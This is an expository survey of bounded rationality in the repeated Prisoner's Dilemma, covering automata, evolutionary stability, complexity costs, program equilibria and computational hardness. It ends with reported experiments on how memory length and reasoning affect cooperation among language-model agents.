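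## Which outcomes survive when players randomise or strategies compete in a population?

When the cost per state is low, password machines, turn-taking and mutual defection are all equilibria. Muhammad and Joseph show that mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every cost. Nash equilibrium alone doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach.

We can narrow the list by imagining a large population of machines that meet at random in pairs. Machines that earn more become more common, and new ones occasionally appear. An outcome that a few new machines can overturn is unlikely to last.

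### Stability against newcomers

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants cannot spread when everyone else uses it. Mutants mostly meet residents, so the standard definition first compares how the two perform against residents. A mutant that does worse dies out. If they do equally well, the resident must do better than the mutant against mutants. Neutral stability is a weaker condition that only requires the resident to do at least as well in this second comparison, so mutants that match it in both comparisons can become more common by chance.

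If everyone uses the same deterministic machine, both players in a match always make the same move. They therefore cannot take turns, which requires one to start in Take and the other in Give. This leaves open how much of the time they cooperate.

### When to count complexity

*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1992) modifies the definition of evolutionary stability for lexicographic costs. The modified test compares long-run average payoffs against residents, then against mutants, and compares the automata's numbers of states only if both payoff comparisons are tied.

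Mutual defection does not survive when strategies compete in a population. Suppose a few grim triggers appear in a population that always defects. A grim trigger loses a point in its first round against a defector, but its long-run average is still 1, the same as the defector's. When two grim triggers meet, they each average 3. Grim trigger therefore spreads, even though it needs an extra state.

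Partial cooperation doesn't survive either, because a mutant can open with an unusual move to identify its own copies, then cooperate fully with them and play the usual pattern with residents. The residents have no unused states for punishing it forever, and the opening move doesn't affect long-run average payoffs. Binmore and Samuelson conclude that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive, even in populations where different machines coexist. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this means permanent cooperation after an opening phase. The password machine with two opening defections therefore survives.

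*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) reaches the opposite conclusion with the same lexicographic costs. Volij applies the standard definition of evolutionary stability and includes complexity in the utility from each match. The number of states therefore counts when mutants and residents are first compared by how well they do against residents, before any gains mutants make from meeting each other are considered. Grim trigger can no longer invade a population of defectors, because it earns the same average payoff against them but uses one more state.

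Volij compares two machines to show the difference. The resident has three states and cooperates until its opponent's second defection. The mutant has two states and defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates forever. They average 3 against each other, as do two residents, but two mutants defect forever and average 1. If each state costs λ and mutants make up a share ε of the population, the resident gets 3 − 3λ and the mutant gets 3 − 2ε − 2λ. The mutant does better if

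ε < λ/2.

The mutant can invade under the standard definition, which holds λ fixed while the group of mutants becomes ever smaller. Binmore and Samuelson's test instead treats λ as negligible compared with any group of mutants, so the resident is safe. Swinkels and Samuelson (2003) likewise attribute the difference to the order of the two limits.

Volij objects that Binmore and Samuelson's test can approve a machine that is not even a best reply to itself, which happens if these two machines are the only ones available. But cooperation can continue even when a machine fails the standard test. At λ = 0.01, the mutants have an advantage only while they make up less than 0.5% of the population, so they would settle at about that share and the residents would go on cooperating.

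### Machines that lose the ability to punish

Volij proves that always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable machine. For any machine with at least two states, he constructs a look-alike of the same size that changes state as if the opponent always did what was expected. For example, the look-alike of the two-defection password machine defects twice and then cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does.

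Residents and look-alikes play identically when they meet, and they have the same costs. The look-alikes can therefore become more common by chance, although nobody gains by switching to them. A player who always defects averages 7/3 against a resident but 5 against a look-alike. If look-alikes make up a share *x* of the population, always defecting is better than the residents' strategy when

7/3 + 8*x*/3 − λ > 3 − 3λ, or *x* > 1/4 − 3λ/4.

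At λ = 0.1, defectors can invade once 17.5% of the population has lost the ability to punish. Cooperation under grim trigger breaks down because players save a state by dropping the threat to punish, but here the threat can disappear even though dropping it saves nothing.

Neutral stability allows mutants that do as well as the established strategy, but no better. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, subtracts a small cost for each state from the long-run average payoff. Neutrally stable strategies can then approximate any payoff between mutual defection and full cooperation. Cooper attributes the sharp contrast with Binmore and Samuelson's result to his use of positive costs instead of lexicographic ones. Volij disagrees, because each of the standard stability tests gives the same result with either kind of cost.

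| Test | When states count | Mutants that do equally well | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore and Samuelson | After payoffs against residents and mutants | Tolerated | Full cooperation after an opening |
| Cooper | In every match | Tolerated | Almost any level of cooperation |
| Volij | In every match | Not tolerated | Constant defection only |

Volij's argument about the tests is convincing, but it doesn't settle which test describes a real population. He also models a population whose members observe a sample of others' machines and choose a best reply. If machine size is limited, everyone eventually defects in every round. The proof shows only that each step towards defection has a positive probability, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens.

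Look-alikes spread by chance only while nobody exploits them. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) studies a population that always contains some exploiters. A machine's share of the population grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. Schlag's example has T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, so one opening defection is enough for a password. He calls the machine that uses this password "Tat for Tit" and its look-alike "toothless". The exploiter keeps defecting against the toothless machine but cooperates with Tat for Tit after Tat for Tit punishes it once.

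With δ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.01 per state, his formulas give the row machine these payoffs:

| | Against Tat for Tit | Against toothless | Against exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tat for Tit** | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.08 |
| **Toothless** | 2.68 | 2.68 | −0.92 |
| **Exploiter** | 2.61 | 4.47 | 2.40 |

Tat for Tit and the toothless machine, which cannot punish, earn the same when there are no exploiters. Even a few exploiters give Tat for Tit an advantage over the toothless machine, and this keeps the ability to punish common. But exploiters do better than Tat for Tit if more than about 4% of the population is toothless, so this protection works only if toothless machines are rare to begin with.

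Schlag proves that, if such exploiters are already present, Tat for Tit belongs to a stable set of populations when players are very patient and costs are small. Under a further condition on the payoffs, the only other machines that do are always defect and Tat for Tit's look-alikes. Mistakes may have a similar effect to exploiters. Volij notes that in 1990 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin found that cooperation was the only stable outcome in a version of the game with rare mistakes.

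### The effect of cost and population size

A population of defectors is also protected against mutants if each state has any positive cost. Van Veelen and García prove that it then has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share of the population that any mutant must exceed before it can spread.

Grim trigger shows how high this barrier can be. On the scale where a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1, grim trigger earns 1 − δ less than a defector does in a match with a defector. In a match with another grim trigger, it earns 4δ − 2 more than a defector would. It also pays for one more state. It therefore spreads only if its share of the population exceeds

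(1 − δ + λ)/(3δ − 1).

| Discount factor (δ) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.8% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Long-run average | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Cooperative strategies have no such barrier, since look-alikes can open the way for defectors. Even so, when costs are low, the populations in van Veelen and García's simulations do not spend nearly all their time defecting. In a finite population, chance can spread a machine that does slightly worse than the residents, such as one that defects first and then copies its opponent. Among defectors, this machine behaves like a defector but has one extra state. If it becomes common, a player who cooperates from the start loses a point in the first round and then gains 2 points in every later round.

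The simulations use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With long-run averages, cooperation is close to zero at a cost of 0.1 per state. As the cost falls, cooperation rises towards its level when states have no cost. Costs reduce cooperation because moving towards it usually requires more states, while moving away from it often requires fewer.

Cooperation stays below 100% even when states are free, although Binmore and Samuelson's result might suggest otherwise. Their criterion rules out machines with idle punishment states, but these machines can persist when idle states cost almost nothing. Some of them cooperate only part of the time and permanently punish any mutant that tests whether they would accept a better arrangement.

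Larger populations cooperate less in the simulations, because a machine with even a small disadvantage is less likely to spread by chance. Rare mutants are also less likely to pass the barrier, since a 1% barrier is one player in a population of 100 but 100 players in a population of 10,000. In the published 2019 version of their paper, van Veelen and García conclude that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without complexity costs, depending on the cost and the population size.

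In Ho's simulations of a game of known length, cooperation also broke down when machines were penalised for their size, but not when the penalty rose with how often they switched states.

This difference makes sense because two cooperating grim triggers stay in one state and save nothing by dropping the other. A machine that counts to the last of 20 rounds must switch 19 times, so a penalty of 0.11 points per switch outweighs the 2 points it gains by defecting in that round. A size penalty also discourages counting, but it rewards players for dropping punishment states. Van Veelen and García caution that Ho's runs lasted only 100 generations, which seems too short for strong conclusions about how often populations move in and out of cooperation.

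### Drawing a machine at random

With deterministic machines, any cost per state limits equilibrium payoffs to the two lines that Rubinstein and Abreu identified. Hernández and Solan keep a small positive cost per state but let each player draw a machine at random before the game. The folk theorem then holds again, so as the cost approaches zero, equilibria can approximate every feasible payoff pair that gives both players more than mutual defection.

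In their example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the target averages are 7/6 for player 1 and 19/6 for player 2. To reach these averages, the players repeat a six-round cycle with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which only player 1 cooperates. Deterministic machines cannot sustain this cycle, because player 1 would save states by using the same ones whether player 2 is supposed to cooperate or defect. Player 1 would then not punish either move in those states, so player 2 would defect when it was supposed to cooperate.

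In Hernández and Solan's equilibrium, the players do reuse states in this way, but they hide which ones. Play has three phases, whose length depends on a large number *k*:

1. Both players defect for *k*³ rounds.
2. They alternate between blocks of about *k* rounds of mutual cooperation and blocks of *k* rounds of mutual defection, for 2*k* + 1 blocks.
3. They repeat the six-round cycle forever, reusing some of the states from the second phase.

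If a machine detects a departure from this plan, it returns to the start and defects for *k*³ rounds. The opening keeps the punishment states in use, as it does for password machines. Hernández and Solan compare the three phases to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business.

Randomising protects the reused states because each player draws one of *k*/4 machines that reuse different states, so the opponent doesn't know where it can defect safely. A wrong guess leads to another *k*³ rounds of punishment. To exploit *L* of the possible machines, a player needs at least *Lk*³ states, while the average gain is at most 12*L*/*k* per round. Trying to exploit them therefore lowers the player's net payoff if λ, the payoff deducted per state, is above 12/*k*⁴.

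The cost per state, λ, must also be low enough that players keep their punishment states, which in this example means below about 1/(24*k*³). With *k* = 1,000, any cost between about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per state meets both conditions. Hernández and Solan call their machines "outrageously large". Here each machine has about a billion states, at a total cost of between 0.01 and 0.04 points per round, and the game begins with a billion rounds of mutual defection.

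This construction works only if states have a positive cost. If costs were lexicographic, so that the number of states only broke ties between equal payoffs, a player could build a machine large enough to find all the reused states. Hernández and Solan do not know which payoffs are possible when players randomise under lexicographic costs, but they give an example in which randomising makes new payoffs possible.

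Their theorem does little to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because password machines already sustain full cooperation without randomising when computation costs are small. The theorem mainly restores unequal outcomes like the one in the example, where both players cooperate in only a third of the rounds, so it makes the outcome harder to predict.

A fee for randomising would undo this equilibrium, as it would Neyman's. In an earlier version of their paper, Hernández and Solan reply that the player who chooses the machine may have far more computing power than the agent that runs it. For example, an employer can carefully design the training that a salesperson follows. The randomness can also come from the population, since a salesperson meets buyers from different firms without knowing how each firm trained its buyers. In that case, nobody has to randomise, but the population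 needs the right mixture of machines. All the machines in the mixture earn the same payoff, so their shares can drift, as they do with look-alikes, until one machine is common enough to be worth exploiting.

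## What changes when players are general programs with limited length or running time?

An automaton that waits until round N to defect needs at least N states, and the complexity measure in Kalai and Stanford's *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (1988) gives the same number. A computer program can instead count the rounds, which takes 20 bits of storage in a game of a million rounds.

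| Strategy in a game of 1,000,000 rounds | Automaton states | Bits of program, beyond a few fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperate with a cooperator, then defect in the last round | 1,000,000 | 20 or fewer |
| Play a random list of 1,000,000 moves | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |

The counter and the random list need about the same number of states, although the list makes the program thousands of times longer. Automata also cannot follow some simple rules. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) gives the example of a player who defects only if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. In an endless game the difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so no finite automaton can keep track of it, but a program of a few lines can. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded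 Players* (Fortnow and Whang) calls finite automata a very weak form of computation and points out that people in business and finance often have powerful computers to help them.

For general programs, a theorist can instead limit a program's length, running time or memory use. The framework in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* can lower a player's payoff as any of these increases.

### Limits on program length

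A strategy's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. In *On Kolmogorov Complexity and the Costs of Carrying out Strategies*, Smith proposes a general measure of this kind and shows that it includes many other measures as special cases.

In *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986), Megiddo and Wigderson extended Neyman's cooperative result to Turing machines of limited size. Chen and colleagues report that the cooperation is approximate and that the proof depends on an additional hypothesis. Lacôte (2005) showed that in games of known length, players can sustain cooperation if and only if the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

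Programs well within this limit can count to the last round, so something other than an inability to count must keep the players from defecting. A long password can do this, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the game has 743,921 rounds and each program may have up to 1,000 bits. Both players use a program that plays a random password of 890 moves and then cooperates, but defects forever if the opponent departs from this plan. If the instructions take 100 bits, the whole program has 990 bits.

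To defect in the last round, a player would also have to store the number 743,921, which takes 20 bits. Only 10 are free, so the player would have to leave out at least 10 bits of the password. The chance of guessing 10 bits correctly is 1 in 1,024, and a wrong guess means defection for almost the entire game. The player would risk well over a million points to gain 2. The password takes up only about 0.1% of the rounds, so it reduces payoffs very little.

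The example also suggests why the program has to be much shorter than the game. A password can use up only one bit per round, so if programs could have half as many bits as there are rounds, a password that filled them would take up half the game. If they could have more bits than rounds, no password could fill them. The number of rounds in the example must also have no short description, because a program can express a number like a million as 10⁶, which might fit into the spare bits.

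Lacôte's condition allows long programs only in very long games. A one-kilobyte program has about 8,000 bits, so the game would need many times 8,000 rounds to meet the condition. In a 20-round game, the limit would be well below 20 bits, which is too few for almost any useful program.

### Limits on running time and memory

A limit on running time does little to stop a player from counting, because adding 1 to a stored number is fast. In a game of known length, players with time to count between moves can recognise the last round, so two grim triggers are not an equilibrium. Memory limits have to be very tight to matter, since a counter for a million rounds needs only 20 bits. Chen and colleagues leave open how tight these limits must be for cooperation to survive in such a game.

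In infinitely repeated games, a limit on time or memory provably removes some Nash equilibria and creates others. Under a limit, an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain from a deviation they can compute within that limit. Raising the limit far enough always removes some of the old equilibria and creates new ones.

Their proof uses a program that sets its opponent problems. For example, suppose that player 1's program gives player 2 a choice in the first round:

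- If player 2 defects, the program plays grim trigger from then on, and player 2 can average 3 by cooperating.
- If player 2 cooperates, the program asks for the factors of larger and larger numbers, which player 2 has to spell out in its moves. It cooperates as long as the answers are right, even if player 2 defects in all the other rounds, and defects forever after a wrong answer.

If player 2 can factor the numbers, the second option earns it an average of nearly 5, provided that answers take up few of the rounds. Player 1 can check an answer by multiplying, which is much easier than factoring. If factoring takes player 2 too long, the first option is better, and the players cooperate from the second round. With a faster computer, player 2 would exploit player 1 instead, and this equilibrium would disappear.

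More computing power can therefore break a particular cooperative equilibrium, but patient players in an endless Prisoner's Dilemma can still cooperate in equilibrium. If both play grim trigger, neither can gain by switching strategies, even with unlimited computing power, and nearly any computer can run it.

### When computing uses up playing time

Running time matters more if the game continues while a player is thinking. Mor and Rosenschein replace the fixed number of rounds with a fixed amount of time, N ticks of a clock. In each tick, a player can cooperate, defect or wait. If only one player waits, both get 0 for that tick. If both wait, each gets H, which is 0 or less.

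Players who can compute instantly would never wait if P is above 0 and H is below 0, because defecting is always better. The game is then an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, in which both players always defect. Mor and Rosenschein instead assume that each comparison takes at least one tick. Grim trigger needs one comparison per tick, to check whether the opponent cooperated, so two grim triggers can move in every tick and each earn N × R.

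A player who wants to defect in the last tick must also compare a counter with N. This takes an extra tick, in which the player waits. Grim trigger treats waiting like defection, so by the last tick the opponent is defecting too. The player earns R in N − 2 ticks, then 0, then P. Checking the counter is therefore not worthwhile if

(N − 2)R + P ≤ NR, or P ≤ 2R.

Since R is larger than P in any Prisoner's Dilemma, this holds whenever R is above 0. The table gives the totals against grim trigger over 20 ticks, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

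| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in every tick | 60 |
| Cooperate for 18 ticks, check the counter, then defect | 55 |
| The same, if the opponent ignored the pause | 59 |
| Defect in the last tick without having to check | 62 |

Even if the opponent ignored the pause, the player would lose 3 points by waiting and gain only 2 by defecting. Backward induction begins with the claim that both players will defect in the last tick. That claim is false for two grim triggers, because a player loses more points by finding out which tick is last than it gains by defecting in it, so the induction cannot begin. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player can't gain by cooperating or waiting while the other always defects.

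Adding the same amount to T, R, P and S changes nothing in the ordinary game, but here it changes how much a player loses by waiting. If mutual cooperation gave a payoff only slightly above 0, a player would lose little from the wait itself, and the opponent's reaction would have to be the main deterrent.

The result also depends on Mor and Rosenschein's assumption that a player can compare fewer than log₂N bits per tick, which is enough to check a single move but not a whole counter. If any comparison took just one tick, a player could stop checking the opponent's moves and check the counter instead. It would then never have to wait and could defect in the last tick. Mor and Rosenschein also take for granted that a player can't compare a few bits in each tick while continuing to cooperate. Finally, they have to limit memory or the time for designing a strategy, because otherwise a player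 could prepare a separate plan for every possible N.

These conditions are hard to meet with modern hardware. In a game of a million ticks, the player must be unable to compare two 20-bit numbers in the time it takes to make a move, but an ordinary processor can do this in about a nanosecond. The model fits better if recognising the end of a relationship takes investigation, such as finding out whether a business partner is about to close down, and if opportunities pass in the meantime.

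Mor and Rosenschein also let players leave their partners and be matched with new ones. If some other players are cooperative and rematching is immediate, a player gains on average by leaving a partner who pauses without provocation, because that partner is not following a cooperative equilibrium strategy. They concede that immediate rematching is unrealistic. They also show that if the chance of meeting a cooperative player never falls below some fixed positive level, a player can guarantee a total that falls short of N × R by only a constant amount, however long the game is.

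### Programs that read each other's code

In all of these models, players choose their programs without seeing the opponent's. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each program receives the other's code as input. Two players can then cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. A player who switches to a different program faces defection.

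Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, because each simulation includes a simulation of the other program. Tennenholtz avoids this by banning loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows any program but multiplies a player's payoff by d^t, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes and d is slightly below 1. A player whose program never finishes gets nothing. Fortnow suggests a d of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a million steps would reduce a payoff of 3 to about 2.999997.

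In his equilibrium, each program first checks whether the opponent's code matches the agreed program. If it doesn't, the program simulates the opponent to find its move and chooses the reply that is worst for the opponent. If the code matches, the programs combine random strings that the players wrote into them. The result selects a pair of moves with the agreed probabilities, and neither player can influence it by choosing a different string.

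For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who deviates gets at most 1, by defecting immediately, so cooperation is better as long as 3d^t is above 1. At Fortnow's value of d, this allows about 1.1 trillion steps for checking the code.

Players keep their threats despite the cost of checking, unlike in Rubinstein's model, where a state cost leads players to drop them. A player could save time by submitting a program that always cooperates, but the opponent would read the code, notice the change and defect.

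Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this model. If d is close enough to 1, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that give each player at least what it could get if the opponent saw its move before replying. In matching pennies, this makes punishment harsher than in an ordinary repeated game, because a program that simulates its opponent always wins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it makes no difference, since defection is already the worst reply to either move. Equilibrium payoffs there range from those of mutual defection to those of full cooperation and include unequal ones such as 4 and 1.5, even though the game has only one round. As in endless games, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. To reach it, the players must also agree on the exact text of the program, since even a harmless difference in wording would lead to defection.

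The theorem requires non-negative payoffs and a game in which both players can do better than their punishment payoff. Otherwise, even a tiny penalty for computing time can matter. In one of Fortnow's examples, player 1 can always get a payoff of 1 and never more. Checking the opponent's code can only reduce that payoff, so player 1 moves immediately and cannot enforce an agreement.

Time costs also change games such as chess, where computing is the main difficulty. In the usual theory, perfect play is the only Nash equilibrium of chess. If each step of computation lowers a player's payoff, searching the whole game would take so many steps that the player would do better to resign at once. Fortnow suggests, without proving it, that the equilibrium with time costs would look more like real chess, in which players examine a limited number of moves and then judge the position.

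### The cost of finding an equilibrium

A penalty for running a program doesn't account for the work of choosing it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast general method for these problems. Repeated games seemed easier because the folk theorem provides so many equilibria, and Michael Littman and Peter Stone published a method for two players in 2005. But *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a 2010 proof by Borgs and colleagues that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in repeated games with three or more players. The proof turns any one-shot game into a repeated game with one extra player, so that an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game would reveal one for the one-shot game.

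Adding a third player makes punishment difficult. Suppose two players can punish the third only if both go to the same one of two places and the third cannot guess which. If each tosses a coin separately, they go to different places half the time. They need a shared secret, but the third player observes all their moves.

Halpern and colleagues solve this problem with two changes to the model. Players can only use programs that run in polynomial time, including when they deviate, and they can remember the results of earlier computations. The method also assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The equilibrium then works as follows:

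1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of moves that gives the desired average payoffs.
2. If one player deviates, the others use their moves as zeros and ones to send each other public keys and an encrypted random number.
3. They use this number to generate a long series of moves that looks random to the deviator, and punish the deviator with it forever.

An algorithm can find these strategies in polynomial time. The deviator sees every message but doesn't have enough computing time to decrypt them. With unlimited computing power, it could break the encryption and predict the punishment. The equilibrium is only approximate because players with limited time may have no best reply. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) explains that whatever program a player uses, another program might do slightly better by spending a little longer on decryption.

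*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* adds a version in which punishment ends after a limited time, so that players would be willing to carry it out. Players in this version also change their keys regularly, so an opponent who happens to have the right key gains little from it.

Neither result makes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma easier or harder to find. The hardness result concerns a method that works for every game with at least three players. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two, and grim trigger takes one sentence to describe. Players also don't need the encrypted punishment, because constant defection is the harshest punishment and works even if the opponent predicts it. The same is true of larger groups if defecting is always best for the player who does it and worst for everyone else.

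It can still be hard to find the best reply to a particular opponent, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chen and colleagues describe a program that treats the opponent's first n moves as true or false values for the n variables of a logical formula, then cooperates only if these values make the formula true. To do well against it, a player must find such values, which is an NP-complete problem, although the program itself only has to check them. Fortnow and Whang prove that some fast programs are even harder to play against, because a best reply exists but no program can carry it out or come within 0.99 points per round of its score.

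These programs are deliberately obscure. Players who have to learn about each other during the game might face this problem, but two players who know that they both use grim trigger don't. Fortnow and Whang construct an automaton with n states that defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of n − 1 moves. If the automaton has 21 states, an opponent who doesn't know the sequence may need more than a million rounds to find it. Players can easily discover the two or three defections at the start of Rubinstein's cooperative equilibrium by trial and error, but nobody could find an 890-move password that way.

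## How do reasoning and memory affect cooperation among language-model agents?

An agent built on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, reads a prompt with the rules of the game and a record of earlier moves, then writes its next move as text, whereas an automaton or a Turing machine follows a fixed program. Researchers can vary the agent's memory by including more or fewer past rounds in the prompt. They can also let it reason by writing out its thinking before it chooses a move. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, longer records and more reasoning often reduced cooperation, but some models kept cooperating even when they had both.

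### Longer records of past play

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in games of up to 500 rounds. They tested seven openly available models in four games and varied the number of past rounds shown in the prompt from zero to 80. After each round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing. The prompt told the agents this probability and instructed them to maximise their long-run total payoff.

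In their Prisoner's Dilemma, T is 300, R is 200 and P is 100, so two agents playing grim trigger are in equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50%. An agent needs only one round of history to play grim trigger, because it can cooperate first and then keep cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round. A longer history doesn't remove this equilibrium, so full cooperation is possible in equilibrium at every history length except zero, where agents can't reward or punish past moves.

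The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in this game.

| Model | Reasoning | No history | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 87% | 99% | 85% | 71% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 47% | 99% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 82% | 100% | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
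| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-20B cooperated far less with a long record than with a short one, even without reasoning. Gemma-3-12B cooperated fully whenever it had any history, and the four models not in the table did the same or came within 0.1 percentage points of full cooperation.

When the models could not see past moves, most cooperated if they gave only a move but often defected if they reasoned. Defection is the best reply in this setting because an opponent that cannot see past moves cannot respond to them, so reasoning brought the models closer to the standard prediction here.

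Declines were more common in the other games. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or contribute it to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. GPT-OSS-120B with reasoning contributed 75% of the time when given two rounds of history and 4% when given 80. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays each player 10 points and mutual defection pays 4. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51% with two rounds of history to 10% with 80, and its average payoff fell from 8.6 points to 5.2.

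Liu and colleagues count a "memory curse" in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines in cooperation are small, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

### What the record contains

The length of the prompt does not explain the decline. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all but the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in the five models they tested.

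A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may defect for no strategic reason. An opponent with a two-round record of play sees that defection for two rounds, while one with an 80-round record sees it for 80. When agents with these two record lengths played each other, the agent with the longer record cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the difference in cooperation rates was 28 percentage points.

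Liu and colleagues also retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They take this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. However, 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Full cooperation between two copies of a model also does not show whether either would still punish a defector.

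In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found a similar effect with written lessons instead of records of play. Groups of four different models played a ten-round public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could contribute some of them to a pot, which grew by 60% before the agents shared it equally. Agents could then spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent took three from the target.

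Some groups played shorter games first. After each one, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a lesson that became part of the agents' prompts. One lesson, from a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, described cooperating early and defecting in the last round as the dominant pattern, and suggested that agents respond by either always cooperating or defecting from the start.

| Preparation | Average payoff in the ten-round game |
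|---|---|
| None | 211.7 tokens |
| Earlier games with strategic lessons | 153.6 tokens |
| The same games with neutral advice | 251.1 tokens |

An agent would earn 200 tokens if nobody contributed or punished. Contributions can only raise the group's average, so the groups with strategic lessons must have lost at least 46 tokens per agent to punishment. Agents that played the same games but then received neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, had no such losses, so the lessons caused the harm rather than the games themselves. Many agents applied a conclusion about three-round games to a longer game with different rules. Madmoun and Lahlou classified 62% of the reasoning examples from agents with strategic lessons as this kind of pessimism, compared with less than 5% for agents with neutral advice.

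### Reasoning before each move

Liu and colleagues repeated all their games with agents that gave only a move, without reasoning first. With 80 rounds of history, agents cooperated more without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, less in four and equally in seven. Many of the differences are small, and each setting had only three runs, but a few differences are very large. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game, where it never contributed without reasoning and contributed 53% of the time with it.

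Models trained to reason, such as the GPT-OSS models, might still do some reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt asks only for the move.

The cooperation rate can also exaggerate the effect of reasoning. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the fourth game, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation. With two rounds of history, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 1% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Yet without reasoning it averaged 4 points per round, the same as each player gets when both claim 4.

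Liu and colleagues report that two 2025 studies, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that models trained to reason can cooperate less than models without that training. In the second study, agents play a repeated public goods game and can punish or reward each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Its full title describes the reasoning models as "free-riders", players who benefit from others' contributions without making their own.

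Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models may also differ in other parts of their training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Two of its 25 models had both a standard version and a "thinking" version, which reasons at greater length before answering. A third pair consists of two related models from DeepSeek. The table shows the cooperation rates of all three pairs over ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

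| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

Longer reasoning made little difference to the overall cooperation rates of the Claude and Gemini models. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3 because it forgave more defections. The standard models usually gave some reasons for their moves too, so these results only compare more reasoning with less.

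The evidence suggests that reasoning lowers cooperation more often than it raises it, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the game. Less cooperation doesn't always mean more rational play. In Liu and colleagues' endless games, agents with at least one round of history can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and they earn more than agents who defect.

### The last round

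Affonso's cooperation games usually lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round number and the full history, so the agents didn't have to keep count. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
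| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
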